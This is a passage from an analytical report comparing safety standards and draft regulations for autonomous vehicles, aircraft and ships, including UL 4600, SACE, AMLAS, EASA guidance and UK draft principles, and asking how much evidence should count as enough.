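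UL 4600 has a wider scope. Under it, developers write a safety case for the whole system, count damage to property and the environment as losses, and work through long lists of prompts about unusual conditions. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas car makers tend to judge each hazard separately. Suppose a team finds 20 hazards and accepts each one because it would cause only one death per billion miles. Together, the hazards would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the American rate of 1.09 for human drivers.

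A developer can follow UL 4600 and still set a low safety target, because the people who write the safety case also define "safe" in it. They must argue for their definition, so an assessor can object, but the standard has no fixed definition that the assessor could apply instead. ISO/TS 5083, a newer international specification for automated driving systems, is another possible starting point. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* uses both.

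The University of York's SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, addresses the problem of hazards missing from a finished table by requiring developers to argue, with evidence, that their list of hazardous scenarios is good enough. Its wording requires them to demonstrate that the list is complete, which is hard to satisfy literally because, as the guidance acknowledges, nobody can list every scenario on a city street. In practice, developers can only argue that the list is sufficient.

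SACE also assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Hawkins and colleagues explain that people may tolerate more or less risk from a machine than from a person, and that someone has to weigh the dangers autonomy introduces against those it removes. These are good reasons to leave the definition to others, but a developer who follows SACE still needs one before starting.

### Components that learn from data

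AMLAS, York's companion guide to SACE, covers the machine-learned parts of a system. McDermid and colleagues describe its six phases. For a pedestrian detector, developers might ask these questions:

| Phase | Question |
|---|---|
| Scoping | What does the car rely on the detector to do? |
| Requirements | How far away must it detect a wheelchair user, and how often may it miss one? |
| Data | Do the training pictures show enough wheelchair users, with correct labels? |
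| Learning | Does the trained network meet the requirements? |
| Verification | Does it still meet them on difficult pictures that nobody used to develop it? |
| Deployment | Does it perform equally well on the car's own computer? |

With AMLAS, developers can trace the wheelchair requirement to pictures, labels and test results, though nobody can trace it to particular weights in the network. People who had no part in writing the guide have used it for a braking system that protects pedestrians, so the method can be applied without help from those who wrote it.

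AMLAS does not specify how many test pictures are enough. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 independent test pictures with no misses. For one in 100, they would need about 300. Barker and colleagues write that the guide's methods are still evolving and do not yet suit the highest integrity levels.

Since late 2024, car makers have also had ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 to AI. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), developers must manage the quality and origin of their training data, define the AI component's operating limits and show that the system enforces them while running. They also need evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. These requirements address the right problems, but the trade article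 summarises them too generally to show how demanding they are.

The SASWG's objectives cover three levels, which SASWG (2022) illustrates with a self-driving car. The lowest level is a single computation, such as planning a route. The middle level is the architecture around that computation, including checks on the sensors and on whether the route makes sense. The highest level is the car itself. One objective for the architecture is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." A developer must show that the car meets this objective, or argue that the objective needs only superficial attention. The guidance suggests methods but does not prescribe any.

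Aviation committees have instead restricted where developers may use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that developers train on labelled data beforehand and leave unchanged in operation. It does not apply to any function above DAL C, the grade for failures with major effects, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

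The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set a similar limit and will initially accept no learned components at the two highest grades, A and B, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with an even less critical function, a small neural network at DAL D that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot. Collins Aerospace built it and agreed with the FAA on the evidence the network would need.

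These limits are prudent, but they exclude some of the functions that a pilotless aircraft would need most, such as finding a clear place to land. Robotaxis already depend on learned components to detect pedestrians, where a mistake can kill, and the draft standard would not cover a comparable function on an aircraft.

EASA's guidance also includes an objective that requires developers to calculate limits on how much worse a network could perform on inputs it has not seen. Developers may not yet know how to do this. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the MLEAP research project is still investigating practical methods.

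### Nobody in charge on board

One of SACE's eight stages covers what happens when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for. Developers must show that the system can cross the boundary of those conditions safely in both directions and follow a strategy for reducing risk while outside. They must also show that it can recognise the boundary, which is still the hardest part.

Aviation rules have only started to deal with an absent operator. EASA sorts AI into four levels:

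| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

EASA's first proposed rules on AI in aviation cover only Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. An aircraft that flew itself with nobody watching would be at Level 3, so the rules would not cover it. EASA explores Level 3 in the latest draft of its concept paper, including operations where the person is remote or absent, but that paper is non-binding guidance.

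Britain's plans for road vehicles assume from the start that there may be no driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, which the Secretary of State must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Several of them match accidents and incidents that have already happened:

| Draft principle | Incident that it would cover |
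|---|---|
| Obey traffic law, signs and temporary restrictions | Robotaxis entering closed freeway work zones |
| Adapt to road and weather conditions | The flooded road in San Antonio |
| Interact safely with emergency services | Robotaxis blocking fire engines in San Francisco |
| Operate only within design limits | A vehicle continuing when conditions exceed its ability |

A developer could not use these principles as a specification. Waymo's engineers could have inferred from "Adapt driving to road and weather conditions" that standing water mattered, but not what depth was unsafe. The principles are more useful to a regulator, who would not have to decide whether anything malfunctioned before refusing to authorise a car that drives into floods.

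China's planned mandatory standard is more specific about remote help. 凤凰网 reported that officials finished the draft on 16 June 2026 and that it requires a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself if it loses its connection or remote assistance.

The effect depends on what counts as "reasonable". If the cars in Wuhan stopped because they had lost their connection, as the same outlet says, they were already following a local strategy, which left passengers stranded in the middle of an elevated road. A more useful rule would require a car that still works to leave a fast lane before stopping, if it can do so safely. Inspectors could test that by cutting the connection on a test track.

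Standards for autonomous ships have taken longer. In June 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) was still developing its code for these ships, and Barker and colleagues expected a mandatory version by 2032. Until then, developers will probably continue to rely largely on case-by-case approvals for limited waters.

### Changes after release

UL 4600 is the strongest of these documents on safety after a vehicle enters service. It requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators and to have a process for turning problems found on the road into improvements. Koopman and Widen contrast this with ISO 21448, which allows for later improvement but presumes that the vehicle is acceptably safe at first release.

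SACE is weaker on safety in operation. The top claim in its model safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", but the guide covers only work done before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues state this limit and expect developers to have other arrangements for managing safety in operation. A developer who completed all eight stages would still lack much of the evidence for the top claim.

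Aviation guidance limits change instead. Under EASA's guidance, any change to the hardware or software that runs a trained model requires an analysis of which safety objectives the developer must reassess. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), the UK's Military Aviation Authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, and warns that systems which adapt during operation would bring "significant certification challenges".

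Keeping a model fixed in operation prevents it from changing unnoticed, but if the company retrains it and releases a new version, some of the old evidence will no longer apply. An impact analysis is a sensible way to find out how much of it is affected, though it works much better when engineers can trace a change to particular functions.

The British government plans to report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform. The Department for Transport left software updates out of its principles because it expects to deal with them through the conditions of each authorisation. Those conditions will matter a great deal, since a company may release many updates between annual reports.

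### Where the documents stand

Many of these rules are still drafts. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot on their draft and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is due in June 2027. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still working towards requirements for particular areas of aviation in September.

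| Document | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published |
| SASWG objectives | Version 4, February 2024 |
| SACE | Version 1.1, July 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, aviation | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA rules on AI | First proposal published, requirements for each area of aviation to follow |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Draft, voting closed 13 November 2026 |
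| ISO/IEC TS 22440, AI in functional safety | One part still a draft in April 2026 |
| EN 50716 amendment, railway software | Draft in April 2026 |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Under development in June 2025 |
| UK safety principles | Draft for consultation, June 2026 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Draft in June 2026, expected in force in early 2027 if adopted |
| China's mandatory standard | Draft for approval, June 2026 |

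The UN regulation could matter most for cars sold internationally. The Department for Transport says the regulation would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a structured safety case and in-service monitoring, and would require authorities to evaluate manufacturers' test methods. That would give legal force to several practices that are now mainly voluntary.

### Adapt, extend or redefine?

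Some engineers want to adapt existing standards. Barker and colleagues propose combining IEC 61508 with TR 5469. They argue that a common standard would be easier to audit and to apply to many ships than individual approvals.

If a component is too unpredictable for any known method, Barker and colleagues propose changing the system around it. A developer could restrict where the ship sails, have conventional software check the component's decisions, or add a safe fallback. The ship would start under close human control and become more autonomous as evidence accumulated, a strategy they call "crawl, walk, run".

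The Yokohama train crash is good evidence for this position, because an established analysis could have found what would happen if one cable broke. The approach also gives engineers a practical way to continue after STPA, which Barker and colleagues think often finds hazards without producing requirements that anyone can verify for an AI component. But adapting standards has limits even on railways, where the railway software committee is still not confident that existing or emerging techniques can verify trained software.

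The SASWG would add objectives for autonomy and leave the rest of an organisation's safety management unchanged. This avoids duplicating established guidance and lets engineers in different industries use the same objectives. It also allows methods to change. The objective about unfamiliar inputs previously referred to training, test and verification data, which implied learning from labelled examples. In 2022, the SASWG reworded it to suit reinforcement learning as well, so developers did not need a new standard.

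An addition like this depends on the quality of what it is added to. The SASWG leaves out matters such as staff competence because it expects the wider organisation to deal with them. That is reasonable for a depot's inspection rules, but riskier when a robotaxi relies on a remote agent to determine whether a school bus is loading, because the agent's competence then affects what the car does.

Koopman and Widen would redefine "safety" so that a system is acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints, only one of which is low total risk. Other constraints could limit how much risk a particular group faces, require the vehicle to obey the law, or rule out a pattern of harm even when each incident is minor. Koopman and Widen would also count harm to society as a loss and stop restricting a safety case to "a given environment", since a vehicle may leave that environment without warning.

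Blocked fire engines show why this idea is attractive. A developer who relied on risk alone would have to estimate how often a stopped robotaxi delays a fire crew, how long the delay lasts and how much it harms people in a burning building. Nobody has good figures for any of these. Koopman and Widen instead suggest a rule that the car must move out of the travel lanes when a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. They also suggest that robotaxis avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

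However, constraints can conflict. A car that has just hit a pedestrian must not move until it has located the person, even if a fire truck is approaching. Someone has to decide which constraint comes first and whose interests count. A demanding set of constraints could also keep a vehicle off the road even if the vehicle would save lives overall. Developers can overlook constraints, just as they can overlook requirements. For example, a robotaxi drove into wet concrete, which a rule about fire trucks would not have prevented.

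For UL 4600, which covers whole autonomous vehicles, Koopman and Widen's point about minimal compliance is a convincing argument against relying on engineers to interpret "harm" and "risk" broadly enough to cover all this, as a defender of existing standards might suggest. They accept that ISO 26262 could keep narrower terms, provided that these do not prevent a design team from using the broader ones.

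The positions are therefore less opposed than they seem. A ship developer could use IEC 61508 for the engine controls, the SASWG's objectives for the perception software, and a set of constraints for the whole ship. Britain's draft principles already resemble such a set. One is that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a fleet that halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would probably fail it.

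### How much evidence is enough?

McDermid and colleagues complain that existing guidance, including the SASWG's, generally lacks objective criteria for deciding whether a developer has complied. They admit that their own methods are also imprecise about the level of evidence a safety case needs. Similarly, in Barker and colleagues' worked example of a ship's collision avoidance system, the acceptance criteria for the training data include "data set coverage" and "labelling quality", without a threshold for either.

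Two assessors could look at the same 300 test pictures and reach opposite conclusions without breaking the rules. A developer could then look for the more lenient assessor. The SASWG tries to limit this by requiring users to justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". Written justifications make a weak interpretation easier to criticise, but they don't provide a standard for judging it.

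The usual reply is that fixed criteria would be premature. The Military Aviation Authority says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the problems of AI assurance unless the surrounding design limits the danger, for example with a conventional safety monitor. A threshold chosen now might be wrong, and developers would work towards it anyway. It could also favour today's methods over better ones.

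The Department for Transport considered a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected it. British trials are too small to produce enough data, collision rates vary between types of road, and crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

The objection about data is strong for a modest target but weaker for an ambitious one. Suppose that human drivers have 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, roughly the rate on Waymo's page, and that a trial of 20 cars covers a million miles a year. The table shows how long the trial would need to have a reasonable chance of demonstrating that the cars were safer than human drivers, at the usual 5% level:

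| True reduction in injury crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Distance | Duration | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68 | 17.5 million miles | 17.5 years | About 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 1.3 million miles | 1.3 years | About 74% |

A fleet as good as Waymo's appears to be could therefore show a benefit fairly quickly, but only after it is first authorised. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a target for deaths would still be impractical.

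The British government proposes that self-driving vehicles match "careful and competent" human drivers, rather than meet a numerical target. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. Members of the public in later workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

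Driving examiners may be able to make the required standard of driving more precise. British officials have adapted the framework examiners use to assess human drivers so that it can be applied to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test based on a driver good enough to enter examiner training. Both would give assessors observable behaviour to judge. But a neural network can pass a driving test and still fail in situations that a person would handle.

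It is far easier to write fixed criteria for what developers may not do than to specify when a learned component is good enough for a critical function. The draft aviation standard excludes functions above DAL C and models that learn in operation, and an assessor can check both exclusions with little argument. Regulators could still set firm criteria for narrower questions, such as whether a car leaves a fast lane when it loses its connection.

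### Does conformance prevent accidents?

None of these documents comes with evidence that following it reduces accidents. The SASWG said in 2022 that its objectives were not yet "proven through use" and had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, even though several projects had applied them. McDermid and colleagues list uses of AMLAS in wildfire detection, emergency braking and healthcare, which show that people can carry out the method but not that the resulting systems hurt fewer people. EASA has only a forecast that its proposed rules will maintain the current level of safety.

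The Department for Transport cites Waymo's low crash rates in support of its proposed standard. Those figures compare one company's cars with human drivers. To show the effect of a standard, researchers would need to compare similar vehicles from developers who did and did not follow it. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to adopt a voluntary standard, and their vehicles might have been safer anyway.

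A mandatory rule would make a fairer test, because careless companies would have to follow it too. Suppose ten cities each average one mass stranding of robotaxis every two years, independently of one another, for an average total of five a year. If a new rule on lost connections had no effect, the chance of a year without a mass stranding in any of the cities would be e^−5, or about 0.7%. Such a year would be good evidence of an improvement, although researchers would also need to look at cities without the rule, in case companies had fixed the problem everywhere for other reasons. A rule against something that happens only once in five years across all ten cities would be much harder to judge, because the chance of a year without it would be 82% even if the rule did nothing.
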